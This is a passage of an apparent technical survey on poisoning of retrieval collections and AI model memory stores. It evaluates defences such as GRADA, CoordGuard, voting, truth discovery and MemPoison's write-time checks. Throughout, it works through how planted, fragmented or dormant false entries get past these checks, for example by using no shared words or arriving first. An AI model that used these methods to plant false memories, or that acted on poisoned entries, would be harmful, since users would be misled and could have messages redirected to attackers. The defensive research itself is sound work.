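*GRADA* (Zheng, Gema and colleagues, 2025) measures similarity between passages instead of testing for contradictions. This takes less computation because the model doesn't need to answer from each passage. GRADA builds a graph whose links are weighted by the similarity between two passages, then scores the passages with a version of PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. A passage scores well if it has strong links to other passages that score well. The system retrieves ten passages and keeps the best five.

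GRADA relies on attackers writing passages to resemble the question rather than the honest passages. In the team's data, honest passages had an average similarity of 0.82 to each other, while planted passages averaged 0.35 to honest ones. The best version of GRADA also subtracts a penalty from the link between two passages if both are very similar to the question.

The team planted one passage per question. With GPT-3.5-Turbo on Natural Questions, this version reduced the attack success rate from 55.7% to 3.0%. On HotpotQA, where an answer requires several passages about different things, it reduced the attack success rate from 59.0% to 10.0%, but accuracy without an attack also fell, from 64.3% to 50.0%. Zheng and colleagues note that the method relies on the planted passages being a minority.

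The clustering filters remove groups of very similar passages as probable attacks, while GRADA does the opposite, promoting such groups and removing outliers. Each method is suited to a particular kind of attacker, but neither checks which answer is true.

### More planted passages, fewer honest ones

A small share of a collection can become a large share of what the model reads. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (The Web Conference 2027), Li, Guo and Xu measured how well voting works when this happens. For each question from Natural Questions, they generated three differently worded passages with the same false answer, then took the five top-ranked passages from a mix of these and genuine ones. At least one planted passage reached the top five for 94.1% of the questions, and all three did for 52.9%.

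The team measured attack success only on questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top five. With Qwen2.5-7B as the answering model, attacks against voting succeeded 22.8% of the time with one planted passage, 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. These figures apply to simplified, short-answer versions of both RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG. The two systems gave identical results on every question because, with short answers, the largest set of passages without contradictions is the largest group with the same answer.

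Although two planted passages out of five are a minority, they succeeded about half the time. This was probably because some of the other three passages lacked the answer or contained a different one, so the two that agreed could form the largest group. The result fits Xiang and colleagues' condition, which compares planted passages only with unplanted ones that contain the answer.

Li and colleagues designed CoordGuard to defend against several planted passages that support each other. For each pair of passages, it multiplies their similarity to each other by the lower of their two similarities to the question. It links pairs whose product is unusually high for that question, then groups passages that are connected by links. It scores each group by its size, the average similarity between its passages and their average similarity to the question, and removes the group with the highest score.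 It does not query the model or compare answers.

The team also ran a controlled test that changed only the number of planted passages and kept the question and the honest evidence the same. The table shows those results next to the voting figures, which come from different questions at each level and may partly reflect differences in question difficulty.

| Planted passages in the top five | No defence (controlled) | Voting (different questions) | CoordGuard (controlled) |
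|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 22.8% | 21.3% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 59.1% | 8.1% |

Like the clustering filters, CoordGuard works best when several planted passages form a group and worst when there is only one. The 21.3% is still well below 48.4%, perhaps because a single planted passage sometimes links to genuine ones and the system removes them together.

CoordGuard removed passages for about 90% of questions without an attack, and the share of correct answers fell from 32.8% to 19.2%. Questions with a single source of evidence made up 80% of those on which CoordGuard lowered accuracy. A more cautious version, which acts only on unusually high scores, kept correct answers at 31.5% but allowed 33.1% of attacks to succeed.

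### Why agreement is evidence

A short calculation with odds explains these results. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so odds of 4 to 1 mean a probability of 80%. Let O(H) be the odds of claim H before reading any evidence, and let r₁ to rₙ be reports from n independent witnesses. By Bayes' rule:

O(H | r₁, …, rₙ) = O(H) × LR₁ × … × LRₙ

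LRᵢ = P(rᵢ | H) / P(rᵢ | not H)

LRᵢ, the likelihood ratio of report i, is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose Macungie is in either Lehigh County or Montgomery County, with equal prior probability. Each honest passage names the right county 80% of the time, so a passage that names Lehigh has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4 in favour of Lehigh. Five such passages multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024.

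Now the attacker adds one passage that names Montgomery. The system cannot detect that the passage is planted, so it divides the odds for Lehigh by 4, as it would for an honest passage. The odds are still 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. Each further planted passage divides them by 4 again, so with five planted passages against five honest ones, the odds are back to 1 to 1.

Counting votes is the right method when all witnesses are independent and equally reliable. Each vote for an answer then multiplies its odds by the same number, and each vote against divides them by it, so only the lead matters. RobustRAG's guarantee also depends on this lead. If the honest passages' answer is ahead by more votes than the attacker can add, the attacker cannot change the winner.

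Philosophers have long used the comparison with witnesses. In 1946, C. I. Lewis compared beliefs that support each other to testimonies in court, which can justify a verdict together even if none could alone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* recounts. Erik Olsson's book *Against Coherence* shows that this works only if each witness has some credibility of their own, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, accepts this result but argues that it doesn't refute the view that coherence can justify beliefs. The formula illustrates Olsson's point, because if every ratio is 1, their product is 1 no matter how many witnesses agree.

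### A single entry

Now consider the message that Maria has a new email address, and suppose that one in 50 such messages is planted and false. Before the system examines this one, the odds that it is true are 49 to 1. The system can examine the text of the entry, t, and everything else in the store, s. Together they have one likelihood ratio:

LR = P(t, s | true) / P(t, s | planted)

If the attacker's text looks like an ordinary message about a new address, the wording is equally probable in both cases. If nothing else in the store relates to Maria's address, the rest of the store is also equally probable in both cases. The ratio is then 1, and the odds are still 49 to 1.

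A 98% probability that a message is true does not help the system find the one planted message among 50. If true and planted entries look the same to a test that uses only the entry and the store, the test must flag the same share of each. Among 5,000 messages, 100 would be planted and 4,900 true, so a test that blocked 90 of the planted ones would also block about 4,410 of the true ones. A better algorithm or a larger model cannot improve on this, because the input lacks the necessary information.

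The defences in this section illustrate both sides of the dilemma. In the earlier store of eight entries, only the planted entry gives an address for Maria. When the user asks for that address under RobustRAG, the model replies "I don't know" for each of the other seven entries, so n is 1 and the threshold is 0.2. The planted address has a count of 1 and passes. With these settings, a keyword from a single reply passes whenever five or fewer passages produce an answer.

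ReliabilityRAG drops the same seven entries, so only the planted entry remains and the NLI model has no second answer to compare. The contradiction graph then has one node and no edges, and the largest set without a conflict contains only the planted entry.

RobustRAG ignores "I don't know" replies because many retrieved passages are irrelevant to the question even when there is no attack. If these replies counted as votes, the planted address would lose by seven to one, but so would the daughter's peanut allergy, the dentist's name and every other fact that the store holds only once.

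GRADA would remove the planted address if the system keeps four entries. With the invented similarities from the earlier example, the version without the penalty ranks the address fifth of eight, narrowly behind Maria's dislike of morning meetings. CoordGuard, given the top five entries, would link the planted address to "Maria runs the Lisbon project" and remove both, along with the other two Lisbon entries, leaving only the email signature.

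Neither result shows that the method detected the attack. The same sentence with Maria's true address would have almost the same embedding, so both systems would probably remove it too, and the assistant could not email Maria.

### Reliable sources and copied claims

The argument about a single entry assumes that the system knows nothing about the source. Researchers who combine databases were studying the reliability of sources long before RAG existed, and they call the problem truth discovery. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes the task as resolving conflicts between sources while estimating how reliable each source is. Unlike a simple vote, truth discovery gives more weight to sources that have been right about other things.

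TruthFinder, which Yin and colleagues proposed in 2008, is an early example. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) restates its rules. If source s has trustworthiness Tₛ, the probability that a claim is wrong is the product of (1 − Tₛ) over all sources that make it. Two sources with values of 0.8 and 0.6 leave a probability of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 that both are wrong. The trustworthiness of a source is, in turn, the average confidence in its claims. The algorithm starts with a guess and recalculates both quantities in turn until they hardly change. (The full version also adjusts for similar claims and for sources that may depend on each other.)

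A source's track record offers one way to judge a claim that no other source makes. If a colleague has given the assistant twenty facts and other sources have confirmed most of them, the twenty-first deserves some trust even without confirmation. The likelihood ratio for that entry is then no longer 1, because an unreliable source would probably have a worse record.

However, the method needs overlap between sources, and personal stores have little of it. Suppose an unknown sender has supplied one claim and no other source mentions the subject. The sender's trustworthiness and the confidence in the claim then depend only on each other, so the calculation gives the same result whether the claim is true or false. The system must also know who supplied each entry, which memory systems often don't record. And a colleague's good reputation doesn't protect against an attacker who writes from that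 colleague's account.

Truth discovery also deals with the assumption that witnesses are independent. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example with five databases that list the employers of five researchers. Only the first database is entirely correct. The fourth and fifth copied from the third, with some errors, so these three share mistakes. A majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong.

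Their solution relies on the fact that a question usually has one true answer but many false ones. Two independent sources often agree on the truth, but they rarely make the same mistake. Let ε be the probability that an independent source is wrong, n the number of possible false answers, and c the probability that a copier copies a given value. The probability that two sources give the same false answer is:

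- ε²/n if they are independent
- εc + (1 − c)ε²/n if one copies from the other

With ε = 0.2, n = 10 and c = 0.8, the probability that two sources give the same false answer is 0.004 if they are independent and about 0.161 if one copies from the other. One shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 40, while a shared true answer multiplies them by only 1.2. Detecting copying this way requires knowing which answers are false, but finding the false answers requires knowing which sources copied, so Dong and colleagues alternate between the two estimates.

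In a personal store, two entries that give the same address for Maria might come from two people or from one email that the assistant processed twice. If they come from one email, the repeated entry has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds no evidence and should not count as another vote. Dong's method cannot tell which case applies when there is only one shared value, because it compares sources across many subjects. An attacker can exploit this weakness by planting several entries that agree. The method is also designed for facts that rarely change, such as the author of a book.

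### Indirect contradictions

The single-entry argument also assumes that no other entry in the store bears on the claim, which is often false because facts about one person's life constrain each other. Suppose a planted entry states that the user has agreed to meet a supplier in Lisbon on 5 March. No other entry mentions the meeting, but the user told the assistant in January about a trip to Tokyo from 3 to 10 March.

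The formula can quantify the effect of this clash. Assume that the user is travelling on 10% of days and that an attacker picks a date without knowing the calendar, so an invented meeting falls during a trip 10% of the time. People avoid double-booking, so a real meeting falls during a trip only 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.01/0.10 = 0.1. If the odds that the meeting is real were 49 to 1, they fall to 4.9 to 1, which lowers the probability from 98% to 83%. This is a good reason to ask the user about the meeting, though it doesn't prove an attack, since the user may have cancelled the trip.

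If the store has no record of a trip on that date, the ratio is 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, which raises the odds only to about 54 to 1. A lack of conflict is therefore weak evidence that an entry is true.

Even an email address can be linked to other stored facts. If the store holds the addresses of three of Maria's colleagues and all use the company's domain, a new address for her at another domain is suspicious. Suppose 5% of genuine new addresses are outside the company's domain, while an attacker without access to its email system must always use an outside address. An outside address is then 0.05 times as likely from a genuine update as from an attack, so odds of 49 to 1 that the update is genuine fall to about 2.5 to 1.

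The voting defences would miss most of these clues. ReliabilityRAG compares the answers obtained from different passages to the user's question. If the question is when the user will meet the supplier, the Tokyo entry produces only "I don't know", so the system drops the entry before looking for contradictions. The entry may not even be retrieved, because it mentions neither the supplier nor a meeting. Dong and colleagues' model excludes such links because it assumes that a source's values for different subjects are independent.

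A system could instead compare the entries themselves, but comparing them in pairs can miss a contradiction. For example, one entry might put the user on an eight o'clock train from Porto to Lisbon, another might give the journey time as three hours, and a third might describe a meeting in Lisbon at nine the same morning. At least one of the three must be wrong, but any two can be true together, so a graph of pairwise contradictions would have no edges.

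The experiments in this section all used general questions with passages from the web or Wikipedia, so they don't show how often a personal store contains a useful indirect link. That probably depends on the kind of fact. Dates, places and travel plans constrain each other closely, whereas a supplier's bank account number is compatible with almost anything in the store except an older number for the same supplier.

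## Checking a new entry against what is already stored

A write-time check compares a new entry with what is already stored before the system saves it. For example, it can compare a supplier's new account number with an older one in the store. The check needs only one earlier entry on the same subject, not a majority of entries that agree. The strongest experimental evidence that consistency checks can protect an assistant's memory comes from a check of this kind.

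Screening only the text of a new entry does little against plain falsehoods. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added false statements to the LongMemEval histories, for example that a user has 15 Spotify playlists when the true number is 20. The memory system tested, Aegis, screens every new entry in four stages. This screening caught 83% of commands hidden in outside content in a separate test, but it refused none of the 360 false statements. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%, even though the false statements made up only 1.2% of the stored material. Karunanidhi concludes that the information needed to detect a false statement generally has to come from outside its text. In the playlist example, the store already contained the true number.

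### The MemPoison benchmark

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, built 1,227 test cases and ran them on ten language models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3 Flash and seven open-weight models. Each case starts with some true background entries. One or more planted entries then arrive through a user message, a tool result or a message from another agent, and finally the agent gets a task that depends on its memory. The cases have three levels of difficulty:

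- In 353 cases, a single false entry directly replaces a fact, a preference, an instruction or the state of some task.
- In 253 cases, the attacker spreads the false conclusion over several fragments. Each is plausible by itself, and they do harm only if the system retrieves them together.
- In 621 cases, the planted entry is dormant. It has no effect until a later request meets some condition.

The team ran every case on three kinds of store: one that keeps whole messages, one that splits them into sentence-like facts, much as Mem0 does, and one that keeps both the messages and summaries of them. For each task, the agent received the three entries that shared the most words with the request. A program then compared the agent's answer with the true and the false target. The program agreed with human annotators on 98% of the answers they had labelled as clean or poisoned.

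Without a defence, the attack success rate ranged from 54.7% for GPT-4o to 66.9% for GPT-5. The table shows averages over all ten models for two write-time filters: the consistency check and a novelty filter that looks for unfamiliar content.

| | Single entry | Fragments | Dormant entry | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 62.55% |
| Consistency check | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 20.09% |
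| Novelty filter | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% | 43.39% |

The consistency check stopped about nine in ten of the single-entry attacks that would otherwise have worked. There was little room to improve on this, since even a control that refused every new entry had an attack success rate of 3.70% over the whole benchmark, presumably because some answers match the attacker's target by chance. The result doesn't depend on a few scenarios with many variants. When Gao and colleagues gave each family of related cases equal weight, the success rate of single-entry attacks was 3.98%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0% to 6.5%.

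Success rates also fell by more than half for fragments and dormant entries, but roughly a quarter of those attacks still worked. The check runs on each entry as it arrives, so it can't take later entries or requests into account. Suppose one entry states that the records office now sends out contracts for the Lisbon project, and another gives an address for the records office. Neither contradicts Maria's address, but together they redirect the contract. A dormant entry might name a stand-in for Maria only for when she is on holiday, which contradicts nothing while she is at work.

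Among the other defences in the benchmark, a language model judge did slightly better overall, at 17.84%, and combining both filters with source weighting reached 10.70%.

### How the check scores an entry

The consistency check is a short formula and doesn't call a language model. For a new entry x and an anchor m, it computes a risk score:

r(x, m) = min(1, 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u)

- a measures how many words the entry and the anchor share.
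- s indicates a mismatch between structured items, such as email addresses, web domains or the network addresses of services.
- u indicates update language, such as "update", "replace" or "switch".

The check repeats this for every available anchor, takes the highest score, and refuses the entry if that score is above 0.58.

Suppose the store holds the anchor "Maria's email address is maria@harbour.example", and the assistant is about to save "Update: Maria's email address is maria@northgate.example". To keep the arithmetic simple, let a be the share of the new entry's words that also appear in the anchor, leaving out "is", and let s and u be either 0 or 1. Three of the five remaining words match, so a is 0.6. The addresses differ and the entry contains an update word, so s and u are both 1:

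r = 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.82

The check rejects the entry. It would also reject the earlier version, "Maria's new email address is maria@northgate.example", which scores 0.62 if "new" doesn't count as update language.

The formula does not account for who wrote the message. If Maria has really moved to Northgate, her own announcement gets the same value of 0.82. If one such message in 50 is planted, as assumed earlier, the check would refuse 49 genuine changes of address for every attack it stopped.

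Now suppose the store has no email address for Maria or anyone else. The closest anchor is "Maria runs the Lisbon project", which shares only her name with the new entry, so a is 0.2. There is no other address to conflict with, so s is 0. The score is 0.09 + 0.20 = 0.29, and the system saves the entry. An entry that shares no words with any anchor can score at most 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55, just below the limit, so a false fact on a subject the store has never covered passes, however much harm it could do.

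An anchor can also be misleading. Suppose the store has no address for Maria but does have "Pedro's email address is pedro@harbour.example". The update about Maria shares the words "email" and "address" with this anchor, so a is 0.4. If the check counts any two different addresses as a mismatch, the score is 0.18 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.73, and the system refuses Maria's address because it differs from Pedro's. The check uses the highest score over all anchors, so adding an anchor can raise an entry's score but never lower it. As a store grows, a true entry is therefore more likely to be refused because an unrelated anchor seems to contradict it.

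The formula also misses many real contradictions. For example, the anchor "The user's daughter is allergic to peanuts" and the new entry "The user's daughter is not allergic to peanuts" share nearly all their words, but they contain no structured item or update word, so the score can't exceed 0.45. The false playlist count in Karunanidhi's test would pass for the same reason, unless the check treats plain numbers as structured items. Without a mismatched item, an entry fails only if it contains update language and shares at least 85% of its words with an anchor.

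Nearly every refusal therefore depends on a mismatched item. The check's success on single entries suggests that most of those entries changed an item such as an address or a server name. Such items are common in programming, tool use, desktop work and office handovers, where the cases mainly come from. Only 180 of the 1,227 cases concern a web assistant's everyday tasks. Personal facts such as allergies, habits and family ties rarely contain such items.

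This last weakness comes from the formula, not the general idea. *FadeMem* (2026), a memory system with built-in forgetting, first finds stored entries whose embeddings are similar to the new one. A language model then reads each pair and decides whether the two are compatible, whether they contradict each other, or whether one contains the other. A capable model would recognise the contradiction about peanuts, but it too can only compare the new entry with entries already in the store.

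### The missing cost of refused updates

When there was no attack, agents in MemPoison answered 93.71% of tasks correctly with the consistency check and 94.40% without any defence. On these figures, the check seems to reduce accuracy very little.

But the attack-free runs couldn't have shown any harm from refusing true updates. Gao and colleagues explain that the check "requires an existing reference state", so they write the true background entries into memory without checking them. The attack-free runs include no other entries, so the check never has to decide whether to accept a true new fact. A filter that refused everything after the background entries would have done just as well on this measure.

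RejectAll, a control that refuses every new entry, shows how much accuracy can be lost even when few attacks succeed. For this control, the team removed the information needed for a task from the background and supplied it later as a legitimate update, which RejectAll refused. The attack success rate was 3.70%, but only 2.20% of the answers were correct.

Gao and colleagues report this test only for RejectAll, so the share of true updates that the consistency check refuses remains unknown. The test would probably also be easy for the consistency check to pass. Once the researchers remove a fact from the background, the store has no old value for the update to contradict, which is when the check is most permissive. A harder test would store Maria's old address, deliver her real new one, and then ask the agent to write to her.

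Gao and colleagues set the thresholds of their defences so that about 85% of the entries in a separate clean set would pass, which means they were willing to lose about 15%. If most ordinary entries resemble no anchor and pass easily, a disproportionate share of the refused entries will be ones that change something.

Accuracy can also stay level when a defence withholds true entries. Bhowmik ran memory defences on LoCoMo conversations without any attacker. In one defence, a language model checked each retrieved memory and withheld those it classed as untrustworthy. It withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of the questions, but accuracy didn't detectably change, because most answers didn't depend on the missing memory. Likewise, a personal assistant's user wouldn't notice that Maria's new address was missing until they needed to write to her.

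### The first entry on a subject

In each MemPoison case, the experimenters supply background entries that they know are true, and these normally contain the right answer before the attack begins. The defender of a personal store often lacks this advantage. The models answered very few questions correctly when they could not retrieve any memory, so they depended on that background. Gao and colleagues therefore mainly tested whether a check can protect a fact that is already in the store.

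A new assistant starts with an empty store, so if the planted message about Maria arrives before anyone has mentioned her true address, the consistency check accepts it. A system that treats every saved entry as an anchor will then compare later addresses with the false one. When the user dictates the true address, it scores 0.62 or more, and the check rejects it and leaves the attacker's entry in place. A system could avoid this by using only user-typed facts as anchors, but it would have to record where each entry came from, and many subjects would have no anchor.

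Another approach is to distrust entries because they are unfamiliar. The novelty filter in MemPoison does this with a second formula:

r(x) = 0.55n + 0.25q + 0.20e

Here n is the share of the new entry's words that don't appear in trusted memory, q measures how new the entry's structured items are, and e indicates suspicious signs of an external origin. The filter rejects entries that score above 0.68.

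The earlier store of eight entries shows what this does to a new fact. Remove the planted address, treat the other seven entries as trusted, and then offer the filter "Maria's new email address is maria@northgate.example". The store knows Maria's name but doesn't contain "new", "email", "address" or the address itself. Four of the five words are therefore new, and so is the only structured item. With no external markers, the score is:

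r = 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.69

The filter narrowly rejects the entry. It would also reject the same sentence with Maria's true address, because a true fact is just as new to the store when it is first entered.

An entry that overwrites an existing fact shares more words with the store. If the store already holds "Maria's email address is maria@harbour.example", then "email" and "address" are known words, n falls to 0.4 and the score to 0.47, and the filter admits the false address. Single-entry attacks directly replace something in the store, so they reuse much of its vocabulary, which probably explains why the filter reduced their success only from 45.37% to 41.07%. The filter did far better against fragments, perhaps because some of them introduce new names or addresses, and rejecting one fragment is often enough to break the combination.

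The security company Forcepoint has proposed a similar signal. Its design raises an entry's risk score when a previously unseen domain, contact or vendor appears, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (August 2026). A new doctor or colleague would also raise the score.

The consistency check flags entries that resemble a stored fact but change a detail, while the novelty filter flags entries that resemble nothing in the store. Using both covers more kinds of attack, as MemPoison's combined defence shows, but it can also cause the system to reject true corrections and true information unrelated to anything stored.

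### Newest entry wins

Once a system has found two conflicting entries, it needs a rule for choosing between them. *MemConflict* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, distinguishes three kinds of conflict. In a dynamic conflict, the fact has changed and the new entry should take precedence. In a static conflict, the fact is stable and a stray contradictory mention should not overwrite it. In a conditional conflict, both entries are valid under different conditions, as when someone drinks coffee at work and tea at home. No memory system in the benchmark did best on all three kinds. Mem0 had difficulty with long histories and changes over time, and LangMem was weak on static and conditional conflicts.

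A planted address for Maria creates a static conflict that looks like a dynamic one, because she would use the same words to announce a real change of address.

When entries conflict, many systems favour the newest, which suits honest users. Agent Memory, a service for developers from the internet company Cloudflare, does this for facts. According to Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works*, when a newer fact replaces an older one on the same topic, the service keeps the old version but returns the latest in search results.

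FadeMem applies the same preference gradually. Each stored entry has a strength v, and when a new entry contradicts it, the system reduces that strength:

v_after = v × exp(−ρ × min(1, (t_new − t_old) / W))

The two times are the dates of the new and the old entry, W is a window in days, and ρ sets how strongly the new entry suppresses the old one. If ρ is 1 and W is 30 days, a contradicted entry from three days ago keeps 90% of its strength, while one from a month ago or earlier keeps only 37%. Long-standing facts therefore lose the most strength, although the user may have relied on them without trouble for years. *FadeMem* lowers an old entry's importance even when a new entry is compatible with it, because it treats the repetition as redundancy.

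Such rules let an attacker remove a true fact even if the assistant never reads a false one from memory. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (2026) shows this in Graphiti, which stores memories as a graph of linked facts. When a new statement contradicts a stored fact, Graphiti marks the fact as invalid but doesn't record whose statement caused this. The experimenters used nine LoCoMo conversations, each between two speakers, and let one speaker contradict a fact about the other. A single contradicting sentence invalidated the true fact for 158 of 187 targets (84%), while an unrelated sentence invalidated none.

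The answering model then received only facts that belonged to the victim or to both speakers, so a published defence against poisoned entries had nothing to remove. The damage was missing information, which comparing the retrieved entries with one another cannot reveal.

### How Mem0 resolves conflicts

Mem0 has used two different rules, and both favour new information. In the 2025 version, a language model chose between adding, updating, deleting and doing nothing. The pseudocode that Chhikara and colleagues give for this step shows what follows from each choice:

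- UPDATE replaces the old entry if the new one contains more information. A detailed false entry can therefore displace a short true one.
- DELETE removes the contradicted entry but, as written, doesn't save the new fact in the same step.

Under the DELETE rule, a planted message that contradicts Maria's true address could leave the store with no address for her. The next message to give an address, true or false, would then be the first entry on the subject. Like Graphiti, the graph version of Mem0 marks conflicting relationships as invalid instead of removing them. In its experiments, the team prompted the answering model to "prioritize the most recent memory" when contradictory memories remained.

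The current version only adds facts, so an attacker can no longer erase Maria's true address by contradicting it. According to Mem0's *Platform* migration guide, retrieval now handles conflicts by ranking relevant and current information higher. This still tends to favor the newer entry, regardless of who supplied it.

Mem0's reported benchmark scores are much higher for following changes than for resolving contradictions. On the LongMemEval questions about updated knowledge, its score rose from 79.5 with the old version to 93.6 with the new one. On the BEAM benchmark, the new version scored only 35.7 for contradiction resolution with histories of one million tokens, the lowest of its ten category scores at that length, and 32.5 with histories of ten million tokens.

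Dash and colleagues point out that LoCoMo and LongMemEval measure memory under benign conditions, without attacks. When every change in a test is genuine, a system can score well on knowledge updates by accepting all of them, which is the behaviour an attacker needs. A useful benchmark for an assistant under attack would have to mix genuine and planted changes with the same wording, and count errors on both.

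### Oldest entry wins, or the user decides

The reverse rule keeps the stored fact and rejects changes to it. This blocks the planted message if Maria's true address is already stored, but it also blocks every genuine change. RejectAll is the extreme form of this policy. If the attacker's entry was stored first, the rule makes the error permanent.

A less rigid option is to hold the new entry back until somebody decides. *Memanto* (2026) describes a memory system that checks a new entry for contradictions with others of the same type before saving it. If a stored entry gives a project's due date as 15 April and the new one gives 1 May, the system presents both and asks whether to replace the old entry, keep it, or save both with a flag for human review.

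Memanto puts this question to the agent. That works if the agent has further information, such as a calendar or the original conversation. If it has only the two sentences, the system has just passed the problem to another component. Forcepoint's design, as TechRadar describes it, would instead hold a conflicting entry until the user confirms it, and would give extra weight to subjects such as payment instructions, bank details and security contacts.

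Asking the user about flagged entries takes their attention, and how much depends on how often the check flags one. Suppose it flagged 15% of new entries, the share that MemPoison's calibration allowed it to refuse. In Bhowmik's runs, Mem0 saved between 162 and 280 entries from 150 turns of conversation, so the user would face between 24 and 42 questions, or one every four to six turns. The donated ChatGPT accounts had about 32 memories each, which would mean only about five questions in total. The calibration set did not consist of personal memories, so these numbers give only a rough sense of scale. Asking the user is practical for a system that saves sparingly, but probably not for one that saves something at every turn.

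Asking the user frequent questions also makes their answers less reliable. If 49 of every 50 address changes are genuine, a user who approves them all without thinking is nearly always right, but will also approve the planted one. Even a careful user may not know the answer. They know whether they have a peanut allergy, but to find out whether Maria has a new address, they have to ask her some way other than replying to the message that gave it.

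The system can ask fewer questions by waiting until a conflict affects an action. It would save both addresses and ask only when the user wants to send Maria the draft contract. Bhowmik uses the term act-time defence for checks made just before the agent acts on a memory. Most conflicting entries would never lead to a question, because no important action depends on them. When a question does come up, the user would have a reason to care about the answer.

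This arrangement works only if the old entry still exists and the system retrieves it along with the new one, which neither of Mem0's rules guarantees. It also can't help if the store had no address for Maria before the attacker's message supplied one.

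## Asking the model whether an entry is plausible

When nothing else in the store bears on a new claim, the language model's parametric knowledge may still be relevant. Some defences for document collections have the model answer the question from memory, then compare that answer with the retrieved passages. An attacker cannot easily influence this knowledge, because planting a passage doesn't change what the model learned in training.

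### The model's memory as a witness

TrustRAG questions this witness in its second stage, after the clustering filter. Zhou and colleagues describe three steps:

1. The model answers the question from memory in fewer than 50 words, or replies "I don't know" if it is unsure.
2. It reads this text together with the remaining passages and consolidates them. It keeps what is consistent and leaves out passages that are irrelevant, conflict with the rest or look like instructions.
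3. It compares the consolidated text with its own, judges how far to trust the outside information, and gives the best answer it can.

This takes three calls to the model instead of one and about twice as long as ordinary RAG.

*Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar procedure but labels every passage as retrieved or recalled. The model groups passages that agree, proposes an answer for each group, and compares the answers by where they came from, how many passages support them, and whether different sources confirm them. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), the model also considers its confidence in each answer.

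In one of the team's examples, the question is who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model wrote from memory that Zachary Levi does. Four retrieved passages named Jason Lee, so the model gave that answer a confidence of 95% and its own answer 25%, and correctly answered Jason Lee.

The model's memory is wrong too often to be preferred automatically. Wang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 1,000 questions from four benchmarks, with ten passages from Google Search for each. For 19.2% of the questions, the model's answer from memory conflicted with its answer from the passages. Memory was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and the passages in 52.6%. Their method, Astute RAG, chose the right answer in about 80% of them.

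### How much the witness helps against an attack

The conflicts in that experiment came from ordinary search results. Zhou and colleagues measured what the model's memory contributes when an attacker plants passages. They ran TrustRAG with and without the text recalled from memory, using Llama 3.1 8B as the answering model and one planted passage per question. The table also shows how many questions the model answered correctly with no passages.

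| Benchmark | Correct from memory alone | Attack success without recalled text | Attack success with recalled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 70% | 34% | 9% |
| HotpotQA | 38% | 32% | 18% |
| MS MARCO | 75% | 35% | 11% |

The recalled text reduced attack success by about 25 percentage points on the two benchmarks where the model could already answer most of the questions, and by 14 points on HotpotQA, where it could answer far fewer. Three benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect this difference if the protection depends on the model already being able to answer the question.

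The model's own knowledge also helps when planted passages outnumber genuine ones. With five planted passages per question on Natural Questions and GPT-4o as the answering model, attacks succeeded 80% of the time without a defence, 61% with RobustRAG's keyword vote, and 24% with Astute RAG, which draws on that knowledge.

The odds formula for independent witnesses gives the likelihood ratio by which one recalled answer multiplies the odds that a passage is right. Suppose the model recalls the right answer 70% of the time, as Llama did on Natural Questions, and gives the same wrong answer as a false passage 2% of the time. The ratio is then 0.70/0.02 = 35 if the model's answer agrees with the passage, and 0.30/0.98, or about 0.31, if it differs.

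### Facts the model never learned

A model can flag an entry that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, but it has no information about who the user's dentist is or what Maria's email address is. When asked about either, a well-behaved model answers "I don't know" regardless of whether the stored entry is true. That answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds that the entry is true.

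Models can be much less accurate on obscure subjects, even when the facts are public. Wang and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given no passages, answered 82.0% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general trivia benchmark, but 29.8% on PopQA, which concentrates on obscure subjects. Newer models recall more, but they can't learn an address from public text if it was never public.

Astute RAG lets the model write no passage when it lacks the relevant knowledge. In the main runs with Claude, which allowed at most one recalled passage per question, the model wrote an average of 0.69, so it declined for about 31% of questions. For personal facts, it should decline almost every time.

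In the earlier store of eight entries, only the planted entry gives an address for Maria. When TrustRAG's second stage runs on this store, the first step draws on the model's own knowledge and returns "I don't know". The second step finds one address and nothing that conflicts with it. In the third step, the model compares that address with its first answer, which contains no address, and will probably send the contract to the attacker.

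The instructions for the second step could lead to a different result. They tell the model to exclude documents that contain "specific answers without context", which is a sensible precaution against planted passages. But a memory entry is usually a specific answer without context. If the model followed this rule strictly, it would discard Maria's true address and the dentist's name along with the planted address.

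This check is even less reliable if the model guesses. In the *Alvin* example, the model wrote down a false recollection as fact, and retrieved passages corrected it. If the model invented an address for Maria, that address could count as evidence against a true entry, and no other passage would show which was right.

When an assistant rejects an entry about a personal fact, it also can't fall back on what the model learned in training. Wang and colleagues tested questions for which every retrieved passage was unhelpful. Ordinary RAG scored more than 50 points below the same model without retrieval, while Astute RAG came close to the model's score without retrieval because it could ignore the passages and use the model's own knowledge. An assistant that rejects its only entry about Maria's address has no other source for it and must ask the user.

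### Knowing what is typical

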